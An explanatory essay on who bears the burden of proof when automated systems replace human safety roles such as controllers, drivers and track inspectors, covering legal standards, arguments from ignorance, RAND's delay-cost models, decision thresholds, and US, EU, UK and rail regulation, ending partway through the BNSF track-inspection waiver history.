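# The burden of proof in replacing human safety functions with automation

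## What is being claimed, and what is a burden of proof?

Many safety functions depend on people, such as track inspectors, airline pilots and air traffic controllers, who watch a process and step in when it goes wrong. When a company or agency proposes to automate such a function, people usually dispute whether accidents will increase. The burden of proof determines who has to convince whom, and who loses if neither side succeeds. Here, the proponent is whoever says the function can be automated without loss of safety, and the opponent is whoever denies this or says nobody has shown it.

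Suppose a transport authority employs human controllers to keep vehicles apart on a busy route and has recorded one accident per ten million hours of control. A control desk staffed day and night runs for 8,760 hours a year, so at that rate one desk would have an accident about every 1,140 years, and an authority with a hundred desks would have one about every eleven years. A supplier offers software that would do the job with no controller in the room. The supplier says the software will do no worse, but the controllers' union objects.

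### Three positions that sound alike

People who argue about such a proposal tend to confuse three claims: that the job can be automated safely, that it cannot, and that nobody has shown that it can. Let *s* be any system that does the job without a controller, and call *s* safe if it has at most one accident per ten million hours.

"It can be automated safely" then means that at least one safe system exists (∃*s* Safe(*s*)). "It cannot be automated safely" means that every such system, including those nobody has designed yet, would have more accidents than the controllers (∀*s* ¬Safe(*s*)). One safe system would prove the first claim and refute the second. No number of failed prototypes can settle either claim, although a run of failures with a common cause may make the second easier to believe.

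"It has not been shown that it can" is a claim about the evidence. It may be true even if a safe system exists, and even if the supplier's software is one. It may also be true before a good trial and false afterward, with no change to the code. Whether it is true depends on who must be convinced and how strong the evidence must be, so no one can check the claim if the opponent making it won't say what would count as showing it.

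The existence claim is harder to establish than its logical form suggests. Someone who says that white crows exist can prove it by producing one, because anyone can see that it is white. A supplier who produces a piece of software must also prove its accident rate, because nobody can see by looking at it that it will have one accident per ten million hours.

A union that says a machine "cannot" perform a safety function must argue about every possible system, while a union that says "not shown" need only criticize the supplier's evidence. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, calls the first kind of dispute strongly opposed, because each side defends the negation of the other's thesis, and the second weakly opposed, because one side only tries to cast doubt on the other's proof. Walton also repeats a warning from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who compared a debater who takes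 on a needless burden to an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field. An opponent with good objections to a supplier's trial makes this mistake by also claiming that no machine will ever do the job.

A popular rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject this rule because anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one. The supplier's "a safe system exists" is equivalent to "not every system is unsafe", and the union's "no system is safe" is equivalent to "every system is unsafe". They also note that people making a negative claim can carry the burden. Historians no longer have to prove afresh that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, and those who deny it have to make the case. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that the burden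 depends on background knowledge rather than on how the claim is worded, and that it also depends on the consequences when one kind of mistake would be worse than the other.

### Three senses of "can"

The word "can" is also ambiguous. Saying that a system without a controller can be safe may mean that nothing in logic or physics rules it out, or, more narrowly, that engineers could build a safe one with today's sensors, computers and methods. The authority has to decide the still narrower question of whether this supplier's software would be safe on this route, with this traffic, weather and maintenance staff, if the controllers left next month.

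If the software would be safe on this route now, then present technology is sufficient, which in turn means that no principle forbids such a system. Neither inference works in reverse. Disproving any of these claims also disproves those before it. A proof that physics forbids any such system would rule out the supplier's software too, but a proof that the supplier's software fails on foggy mornings would not rule out a competitor's product or next year's version.

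Both sides can confuse whether automation could work in principle with whether a particular system works here and now. A proponent can argue that a controller's brain is a physical system that processes information, that a machine could therefore do the same work, and that the authority should therefore approve the software. But that premise only supports the claim that a machine could do the work in principle, while approval requires that this software can do it here and now. An opponent can make the reverse mistake by concluding from one product's failure in one trial that automation does not work.

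Careful writers make the same shift between claims. In a 1990s report on air traffic control, the U.S. National Academies judged the automation of the day "far from being able to do the whole job". Two sentences later, they called it unlikely that developers of any complex system could ensure it would never fail. Both statements may be true, but the second is about engineering in general, and it sets a standard of perfection that human controllers don't meet either. The headline of Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* is about replacement, but the line beneath it is about tests in London and Singapore of whether AI can make air travel safer. A tool could pass those tests by assisting controllers and still be unable to replace them.

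### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so lawyers have had to define these terms carefully. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), Justice O'Connor wrote that "burden of proof" has been confusing partly because the phrase has covered two separate duties.

The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence on a point before the other side has to answer it. In an example from Pigliucci and Boudry, a murder defendant may need only to raise the possibility of self-defense, even on flimsy grounds, before the prosecution has to address it. In the control-room dispute, the supplier would have to file its trial records before the union had anything to rebut. If the union then alleged that the software loses track of vehicles in heavy rain, the union would have to produce a log or a witness before the supplier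 had to reply.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence leaves the question open. For example, in a dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 2005, the parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that his school district had offered him. The judge who heard the case found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and this time ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court finally put the burden on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents. Officials have sometimes decided ties the other way. Under the "true doubt" rule, which the Supreme Court reviewed in 1994, a person who claimed certain benefits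 won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced.

While the burden of production passes back and forth, the burden of persuasion on the main question normally stays with the same party. Pigliucci and Boudry use a similar distinction, taken from the legal theorist Henry Prakken and his colleagues, between a global burden, which is fixed for the whole discussion, and local burdens, which arise over particular steps. If the union points out that the supplier's safety expert owns shares in the supplier, the supplier has to defend the expert's credibility. Succeeding on that point would not move the global burden to the union.

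The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the law required the employer to prove that they fell under an exemption for outside salesmen. The trial court demanded "clear and convincing" evidence and found that the employer had not supplied it. The Supreme Court held that the employer needed only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, and sent the case back. The burden stayed on the employer, but the standard of proof changed. Criminal courts require stronger evidence than either standard, namely proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Similarly, the authority can approve the software once it thinks the software more likely than not matches the controllers' record, or it can wait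 until it is nearly certain.

A presumption is what a decision-maker takes as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. Courts commonly presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrived. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), the party a presumption works against must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start. Under the rule of the same number and title in the Idaho Rules of Evidence, an addressee who denies receipt rebuts the presumption by offering evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the letter never came. Otherwise, the court must treat its arrival as proved. A transport authority might likewise presume that its present arrangement is acceptably safe. The supplier could not then win by questioning the controllers' competence without evidence.

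### When the burden decides the outcome

The burden of persuasion matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that, after reading all the evidence, the authority assigns probability *p* to the claim that the software will do no worse than the controllers, and that its standard of proof is a threshold *t*. If the supplier bears the burden, the authority approves only when *p* is above *t*. If the union bears it, the authority refuses only when 1 − *p* is above *t*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *t*. Who bears the burden therefore changes the decision only when *p* lies between 1 − *t* and *t*.

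With a standard of "more likely than not", *t* is 0.5 and the region shrinks to a single point, a tie. This fits Justice O'Connor's remark that very few cases will be in equipoise. With *t* at 0.95, the region runs from 0.05 to 0.95, and whoever bears the burden loses nearly every case about which an honest judge would be unsure. The allocation of the burden therefore matters much more to an authority that insists on strong proof in matters of safety than to an ordinary civil court.

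Not every argument needs such a rule. *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) points out that law aims at practical decisions, while people in a critical discussion often want only to raise or lower a degree of belief, in which case it may not matter whether the belief crosses a threshold. Two engineers can finish discussing the software with sixty percent confidence in it, but the authority has to decide whether to keep a controller at the desk. While it waits for more evidence, the controller stays, which is what the union wants.

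### Arguments from ignorance

When evidence is scarce, a proponent may argue that the software is safe because no one has shown it to be unsafe, and an opponent may argue that it is unsafe because no one has shown it to be safe. Logicians call either move an argument from ignorance. The name comes from John Locke, whose 1690 passage appears in ICAR's *Ignorance*. Locke was describing the debating tactic of requiring an adversary to accept an alleged proof "or to assign a better", and he objected that my not knowing a better proof does not make the other person right. In an example about feasibility from Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*, Johnson calls a crewed mission to Mars impractical because of its cost, Hanson disagrees, and when Johnson asks why, Hanson challenges Johnson to prove him wrong.

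Walton describes the form of the argument as a shift from not being committed to a proposition to being committed to its negation. An opponent does this when he goes from "it has not been shown that it can" to "it cannot".

The shift is sometimes reasonable. Hinton (2018) distinguishes the argument offered as deductive proof, which is a fallacy, from the same argument offered as defeasible reasoning, which is good enough for now and open to later correction. The argument can be reasonable, for example, after a search that would probably have found the thing if it were there. In Walton's example, a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy, and a commission tentatively concludes that he is not one.

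By that test, an accident-free trial supports a claim of safety only to the extent that the trial would have exposed an unsafe system. Suppose the supplier's software runs for 10,000 hours without an accident. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, software as safe as the controllers would have a 99.9 percent chance of getting through such a trial without one, and software with ten times the accident rate would have a 99.0 percent chance. "No one has shown that it is unsafe" would be true after this trial, but it would very probably have been true of the worse software too.

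An argument from ignorance is also reasonable when a rule tells the decision-maker what to do when proof is missing. A criminal court acquits because the prosecution has not proved guilt. Walton adds a civil case in which a customer who has lost her receipt says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, and the cleaner's books contain no record of it. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she left the dress there. She would have committed the fallacy if she had argued that she must have left it there because the cleaner could not prove that she hadn't.

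Such a rule can justify a decision, but it doesn't establish any facts. Someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded is right to handle it as if it were, but doing so doesn't tell them whether it is. Likewise, if the authority refuses the software for lack of proof, it has found only that the software is unproven, and the union cannot later cite the refusal as evidence that the software is dangerous.

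### Proving a negative

Both sides in these disputes may complain that they are being asked to prove a negative, and the complaint can be fair. But the difficulty arises when a claim covers more cases than anyone could search, whether it is worded negatively or positively. "There is no vehicle on this stretch of the route" is a negative claim that an inspector can prove by looking.

The union makes such a claim when it says "cannot", which covers every system anyone might ever build. The supplier faces one if the authority asks for proof that the software will never cause an accident, because no one can list every situation the software will meet. The CAUL OER Collective's open textbook *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* gives a parallel from medicine. If doctors have used a drug for only ten years, its maker cannot rule out every harm that might take longer to appear, and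 nobody can fairly insist that it do so. The textbook still generally puts the burden on whoever says that a thing is safe.

In a later passage quoted in *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton observed that fallacious arguments from ignorance often combine a reversal of the burden of proof with difficulty in meeting it, especially where genuine evidence is hard to find. At one accident per ten million hours, such evidence is hard for anyone to find. The supplier can easily demand that the union prove the system unsafe, and the union might need years of work to answer. The union can put the supplier in the same position by demanding proof that the system is safe.

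Either side can replace its unlimited claim with a bounded one. The supplier has to show, to a stated standard of proof, that accidents on this route and in listed conditions will happen no more than once in ten million hours. It need not prove that its software will never fail, a test the controllers would not pass either. The union can replace "no machine will ever do this" with a claim such as "no system that relies on these cameras can see a stopped vehicle in dense fog", which engineers can test in the next dense fog.

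## Who should have to prove the case, and why?

The evidence may leave the authority unsure even after the supplier and the union have narrowed their claims, so it matters who bears the burden of persuasion. People usually put it on the proponent, but their reasons differ, and some justify less than a full burden of persuasion. Critics reply that putting the burden there leads to deaths.

### Why the burden usually falls on the proponent

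An old legal maxim holds that whoever asserts must prove. Either side can reword its claim, so the maxim makes more sense if the burden falls on whoever requests action. The supplier wants the authority to take controllers off the desks, and any number of other suppliers may want the same. If the authority had to approve any software it could not prove unsafe, it would end up with the software it had no time to examine. But putting the burden on the requester also favors whoever likes the present arrangement. Once the authority had automated its desks, a union that wanted the controllers back would have to prove its case, even if the evidence had not changed.

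Richard Whately defended existing institutions more carefully in *Elements of Rhetoric*. He put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change because "a change is not a good in itself", though he was willing to suppose that most existing institutions could be improved. He called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground", like a court's presumption of innocence, which does not mean that most defendants are innocent. Whately also thought that a critic should show that a change for the better is possible, and not merely point to an inconvenience. A supplier who proves that controllers tire at four in the morning still has to show that automation could do better.

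Whately also said that such a presumption can be answered with an opposing one. Every restriction is an evil in itself, he argued, so whoever defends one can fairly be asked to prove it necessary. A supplier could make this argument against a rule that requires a human at the desk. John Stuart Mill thought that deference to existing arrangements could become absurd. In a passage that ICAR's *Burden of Proof* reproduces, he compared it to the law of the Locrians, who made anyone proposing a new law stand with a halter round his neck, to be tightened if the assembly did not adopt the proposal at once. The union can still reply that the rule about human controllers prevents collisions, which are a greater evil than the restriction, but it then needs some evidence that the controllers are what prevents them.

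The case for putting the burden of proof on the proponent is stronger when the proponent exposes other people to a risk. If the software is worse than the controllers, the supplier loses money, but passengers who did not choose the software and do not share in the profits may die. Someone who changes other people's chances of dying for his own benefit owes them a justification, and "nobody has proved you will be hurt" is a poor one. Brad Templeton, who argues for rapid deployment of self-driving cars in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, concedes part of this point when he notes that cars can kill bystanders, while drugs do not kill people who don't take them.

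Templeton also points out that societies let teenagers drive although they drive badly, partly because practice is the only way to make them safer. He suggests that if we accept this risk from a learner, we might accept it from a machine that learns. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, replies that young drivers are a small share of road users and mature within a few years. If automated cars that drove like eighteen-year-olds made up most of the traffic, the roads could become more dangerous for a long time. A more basic objection is that if the software would be safer, the authority also exposes passengers to a risk by keeping the controllers, whom the passengers did not choose either.

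Another reason is that the developer holds much of the information. The supplier knows how its software failed in testing, which versions it abandoned and what conditions it never tried. Scanlon, writing about the assessment of new vehicle technology, observes that for some technologies only the developers can provide the data needed to trace performance. If the union had to prove the software dangerous, the supplier would do best to publish nothing. In *Two New Year's resolutions for developers of automated vehicles*, Smith (2016) proposed that developers publish a "public safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Under Smith's proposal, each developer would explain how it defines reasonable safety, how it will satisfy itself that its system meets that definition, and how it will keep doing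 so over the system's lifetime.

The supplier's access to information supports a burden of production more clearly than a burden of persuasion. The authority could compel the supplier to hand over its test records and decide separately who loses if the records are inconclusive. Controllers also know which vehicles they had to rescue last winter, and the authority may have years of recordings from their desks. By the same reasoning, the union and the authority should have to produce that evidence.

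Finally, a good record may have causes that no one has written down. Whately observed that people with experience in a field often judge very well but cannot give a satisfactory reason for their judgments. He quoted with approval the remark that a physician who can explain every step he takes must be a mediocre one. A controller may give extra room to a driver who sounds hesitant on the radio, although no manual mentions it. A supplier who builds software from the manual will leave this practice out, and tests written from the same manual will not reveal the omission.

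Without a limit, this argument would block every change, including the new radios and shift patterns that authorities introduce all the time. The union can make it more specific by asking researchers to sit beside controllers and record what they do that the manual leaves out. The authority may not have tried to find this out itself. Whately noticed that people who have always had the presumption on their side tend not to look for reasons for their belief until someone attacks it. When the authority does look, it may find that some of the good record comes from wide spacing or reliable brakes, which would remain after the controllers left.

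### The existing system also kills

Keeping the present arrangement while we wait is plainly not safe on the roads, though all these arguments rest on the assumption that it is. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) put U.S. road deaths in 2016 at more than 37,000 and attributed over 90 percent of crashes to human error. Mark Rosekind, then the chief U.S. road-safety regulator, said in 2016, "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect."

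Evidence that machines can do better has since accumulated. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 220 million miles with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. The figures are Waymo's own, although Noema adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance at the U.S. average of one per 74 million miles, cited in Koopman and Widen (2024), *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the comparison unsettled.

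Deaths under the existing system are a reason to change something, but they do not show that automation is the right change. A machine that never drinks or falls asleep may still make mistakes that no human would. Zipper argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if self-driving cars prove less dangerous. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, complain that promoters' talk of lives saved has largely silenced discussion of such alternatives. A proponent who relies on the present death toll should therefore compare automation with both the existing human system and the best available improvement to it.

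### How delay could cost lives

The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate what waiting would cost in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. Their model estimates road deaths year by year in a future with automated cars and in one without them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user must supply:

- how fast total travel grows, and how much safer ordinary cars become;
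- when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread, and how they change the demand for travel;
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

Let *M* be the miles people travel in a year, *a* the share that automated cars drive, *h* the deaths per mile with human drivers and *m* the deaths per mile with automated ones. If we ignore changes in total travel, automation saves *Ma*(*h* − *m*) lives that year. In the early years *a* is small, so it matters little whether *m* is slightly or far below *h*. By the time *a* is large, the cars have had years to improve.

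RAND illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of miles after forty years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. These spread faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in thirty years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. They found that waiting could save nearly as many lives only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

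These numbers depend on what the user puts in. Kalra and Groves say that the model does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), the online version in which readers can build their own scenarios, calls both "deeply uncertain". No one could buy such a car in 2020. Medical Xpress (2017) quoted a critic named Martin, who expected automated cars to reduce crashes significantly but called the analysis "deeply speculative". RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the report.

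The model also assumes that everyone knows how safe the cars are, and this assumption matters more for the burden of proof. Under the early policy, the cars allowed on the road really are 10 percent safer than the average driver, but RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached that level. The model is a good argument against demanding near perfection, but a much weaker one for relieving the proponent of the burden of proof, because it starts with cars that would already have met that burden.

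Public reaction could also undo the benefit. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 finding by Liu and colleagues that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. The RAND report ended by recommending a compromise. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), that allowing cars just better than the average driver "may be too permissive", and that a middle ground might save the most lives.

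Templeton makes the argument without assuming that the early cars are safe. Suppose a test fleet is eighty times as dangerous as human drivers and kills one person per million miles. In 100 million miles of testing, it kills 100 people. Suppose also that the mature cars kill one person per 500 million miles and eventually drive a trillion miles a year. They then kill 2,000 people a year where human drivers would have killed 12,500, so each year of delay leads to 10,500 more deaths. Templeton concludes that people should have to justify caution as well as risk. He admits that if nobody makes such a car safer than human drivers, the deaths in testing will have been for nothing. Koopman and Widen add that future benefits may need discounting for the chance that they never arrive.

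The transport authority with a hundred desks has much less to lose by waiting. Its controllers have about 0.09 accidents a year, so adopting the software a year earlier would prevent at most that many. The argument against delay is stronger the more people the existing system kills.

### Is caution only a preference for what we have?

A proponent of automation may suspect that people are cautious out of habit. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of its examples, some Californian electricity customers had much more reliable service than others. When researchers offered customers six combinations of price and reliability, 60.2 percent of those with reliable service chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of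 the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias in arguments about enhancing human intelligence, but it can also be applied to safety functions. Suppose software already makes a fifth of the routine decisions at each desk, and the supplier proposes raising its share to two fifths. The union says this would cause more accidents. The authority then asks whether lowering the share to a tenth would also cause more accidents.

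If the union says a lower share would be safer, its objection is more than attachment to the present arrangement, but it should explain why it has not asked for less automation. If it says a lower share would also be more dangerous, it is claiming that one fifth is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few possible shares can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the authority had settled on one. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden on the union to explain why one fifth is right. If the union cannot, the authority has reason to suspect bias.

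The union may well have an explanation. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution could have brought a biological trait close to its best value, and the union could make a similar argument about accident investigations. If the authority has revised its procedures after every accident for forty years, the present division of work may be close to the safest one. The limits Bostrom and Ord place on the evolutionary argument apply here too. Traffic may have changed since most of those revisions, and the authority may have been trying to save money as well as prevent deaths.

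The union could also object that controllers may make mistakes while they learn to use the new software. Bostrom and Ord reply that such harms are temporary, while the benefits are permanent. That reply is less reassuring when a mistake could cause a fatal collision, but the authority can still weigh that risk against the benefits.

The reversal test cannot show that the software is safe, and it works best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord note that its result is less definite when a change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. The supplier originally proposed removing the controller altogether, the largest change it could make. A union can consistently accept a little more automation and reject that proposal.

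### Precaution against what?

Opponents sometimes appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Participants in a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

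The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A software fault may cause a collision that a controller would have prevented, and a tired controller may cause one that the software would have prevented, so a rule against taking any unproven risk of a serious accident forbids the authority both to install the software and to go without it. He thought the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and the risks of a new technology are easier to notice than familiar ones.

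Sunstein's objection does not defeat the weak version of the precautionary principle, which holds only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. He also accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes to which no one can assign probabilities. For a control room, the authority can usually estimate how likely and how bad each kind of harm would be, and then decide how sure it needs to be.

### How sure is sure enough?

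Let *p* again be the probability that the automation is at least as safe as the people it replaces. Let *G* be the gain from adopting it if it is, and *L* the loss from adopting it if it is not, both measured against keeping the present arrangement. The expected gain from adoption is *pG*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. The authority should adopt when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

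Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty favors the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains.

Suppose that good control-room software would prevent all accidents, and that bad software would cause ten times as many as there are now. If the present number of accidents is 1, the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, so the authority should adopt the software only if *p*, the probability that it is good, exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Now suppose that good automated cars would prevent 90 percent of present road deaths, and that bad ones would cause 10 percent more. If the present number of deaths is 1, the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, so the threshold is only 0.1.

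At a standard of proof of 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 puts the burden of proof on the supplier, and a threshold of 0.1 puts it on the opponent. Under the formula, which side should bear the burden therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Automation will tend to need stronger proof in aviation than on roads because airlines are already so safe that there is little to gain. Software with one accident per million hours would be ten times worse than controllers who have one per ten million, but ten times better than people who have one per hundred thousand. Doubts about the software that would hardly matter when replacing the less safe people would be decisive when replacing the controllers. A single airline crash can also kill hundreds of people. There are exceptions in both fields. A device that corrects a known weakness in the cockpit may need less proof because it could add much safety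 at little risk, while automated cars may need more where a faulty update could make thousands of them fail at once.

The threshold also depends on what counts as a gain. If the software is only as safe as the controllers, it saves no lives, so any gain must come from lower wages or more traffic. An authority that counted only lives would set *G* at zero, which would raise the threshold to 1. The authority could then never approve such a system. To approve one, it would have to decide how much money or convenience justifies a given chance of extra deaths.

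### What a reversible trial changes

The authority can lower the threshold by making its decision easier to reverse. Suppose bad software would otherwise stay in use for ten years, but a trial lets the authority withdraw it after one. The loss in the control-room case falls from 9 to 0.9, while the gain stays close to 1 if good software remains in use after the trial. The threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, so an authority that is sixty percent confident that the software is good should reject permanent adoption but accept the trial.

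This works only if the authority can recognize bad software during the trial. Suppose it runs the software on all hundred desks for a year. If accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, software ten times worse than the controllers would still have about a 42 percent chance of causing no accident, so the authority would also have to watch for near misses and other warning signs. It would have to keep enough controllers employed and in practice to take the desks back. If it dismissed them on the first day, it would have no realistic way to reverse the trial.

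### Harm to people who did not agree to it

With a threshold of 0.1, a regulator could approve cars that it thought would probably kill more people than human drivers do, because the possible benefit was so large. Critics object that this calculation lets lives saved offset deaths. An early, dangerous system kills different people from those a later, safer one saves, and nobody asked the victims whether they would take the risk. Koopman and Widen call it ethically controversial to expose present road users to more danger so that developers can learn how to protect future ones. They cite a death during testing in 2018 as a reason to worry about hurried development.

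Koopman concludes that developers should have to meet several safety requirements at once, rather than be judged on a single total. Among other things, their systems should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, put no identifiable group of road users at substantially greater risk, and not drive negligently. A very good result on one requirement could not make up for failing another. An authority would apply the formula's threshold only to systems that had already met these requirements.

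Templeton answers that we should judge the risk people impose rather than each death that results. Many people would say it is immoral to kill a few people now to save hundreds of thousands later, but they might accept raising everyone's risk very slightly, for a short time, to reduce it greatly afterward. He adds that the people human drivers will kill during a delay did not consent either. A strict rule against imposing any risk without consent would also forbid ordinary driving.

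Templeton's answer is most convincing when the people who bear the early risk also stand to benefit later, and when the extra risk is small and brief. It is weaker when a supplier exposes people to a danger it could have avoided. Templeton accepts this, and says a developer should take a less risky path if it is just as fast, even if it costs more. In the control room, the supplier could begin by running its software alongside a controller who still directs the traffic, and compare their decisions. It would have to pay for both the software and the controller, but no passenger would depend on the software while it was unproven.

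## How do laws and regulators assign the burden?

A legislature can require proof that a machine is safe before it goes into use, or it can allow its use and have a regulator act if a problem emerges. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer usually loses under the first arrangement and the regulator under the second.

### Approval before use or enforcement afterward

American law regulates new cars mostly through enforcement after they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval before selling them. To force a recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration must prove that the vehicles break a standard or have a defect that endangers safety. The standards deal mainly with equipment, so a company that adds self-driving software to an ordinary car does not have to prove to the agency first that the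 software drives as well as a person, although some states require permits.

The burden moves to a company that wants to leave out required equipment, such as mirrors or a brake pedal. It must apply for an exemption, usually by showing that its vehicle would be at least as safe as one that meets the standards, and the application fails if the agency is not convinced. Self-certification was still the rule in 2026. That May, a House committee approved a transportation bill with the first federal framework for autonomous trucks, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

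In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a fully automated vehicle. Under Regulation 2022/1426, which still governed these vehicles in 2026, the manufacturer must satisfy an approval authority that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. If the authority remains unsure, the manufacturer cannot sell the vehicle. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on existing accident data, but lets the manufacturer justify a different measure.

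Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also puts the burden on the developer. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so in 2026 no developer had yet had to satisfy its requirements.

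European railways have a longer history of comparing new systems with old ones. French engineers use the rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. A designer can therefore accept more of one risk in return for less of another, so a driverless train could be worse at noticing smoke if it were sufficiently better at stopping for signals. EU Regulation 402/2013, in force in 2026, likewise lets whoever proposes a significant change justify it by comparison with a system already in use. The proposer has not met the burden of proof if neither that comparison nor another permitted method shows the risk to be acceptable.

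Enforcement after the event can still place part of the burden on the developer. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors must prove that an employer exposed people to a risk. Section 40, which still applied in 2026, then requires the accused to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If a collision followed an employer's decision to replace its controllers with software, the employer would lose if the court could not tell whether keeping a controller at the desk would have been reasonably practicable.

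### Testing machines on American track

The outcome of a dispute over railway track inspection in the United States depended on the wording of such a test. Judge Jerry Smith (2023) explained in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has for decades required people to inspect track on foot or from a vehicle slow enough to let them see it. They must do so twice a week on busy main lines. Railroads may add automated inspection whenever they like and need a waiver only to cut the human inspections.

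Automated track inspection uses lasers and sensors on a rail car to measure track geometry, including the distance between the rails, their alignment and relative height. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, began testing it in 2014. In 2018, the FRA let BNSF reduce visual inspections on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming, and it also approved test programs for the other large freight railroads. BNSF's program had four phases, and the railroad had to meet a stricter safety benchmark before each new reduction.

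The track workers' union challenged the program and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division v. Department of Transportation*, 2019). FRA regulations allowed the agency to suspend a safety rule for a test only if the suspension was necessary to the test and came with standards "sufficient to assure safety". The union argued that testing the machines did not require cutting human inspections. The FRA replied that it was testing a combination of machines and fewer human inspections, which it could not do while the ordinary inspections continued. The union's witnesses also testified that only people could spot some defects. According to the FRA, most of the defects the witnesses named involved a change in geometry that machines could measure, and the remaining human inspections would catch the others in time.

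A federal court may overturn such a decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", but may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. The judges therefore did not decide whether the FRA was right. The union lost because the FRA had given a rational explanation, even if the evidence left the safety question open.

### The refusal of 2022

BNSF applied in July 2020 to extend the program gradually across its network. In January 2021, the FRA granted a five-year waiver for the original territory and for the 4,635-mile Southern Transcon route, which runs from Chicago to Los Angeles and back. The agency was not ready to approve the whole network because weather, terrain and operations varied so much across it. It set "specific conditions, which if met, will allow BNSF to expand", and said that BNSF could petition to add territory if the first routes went well.

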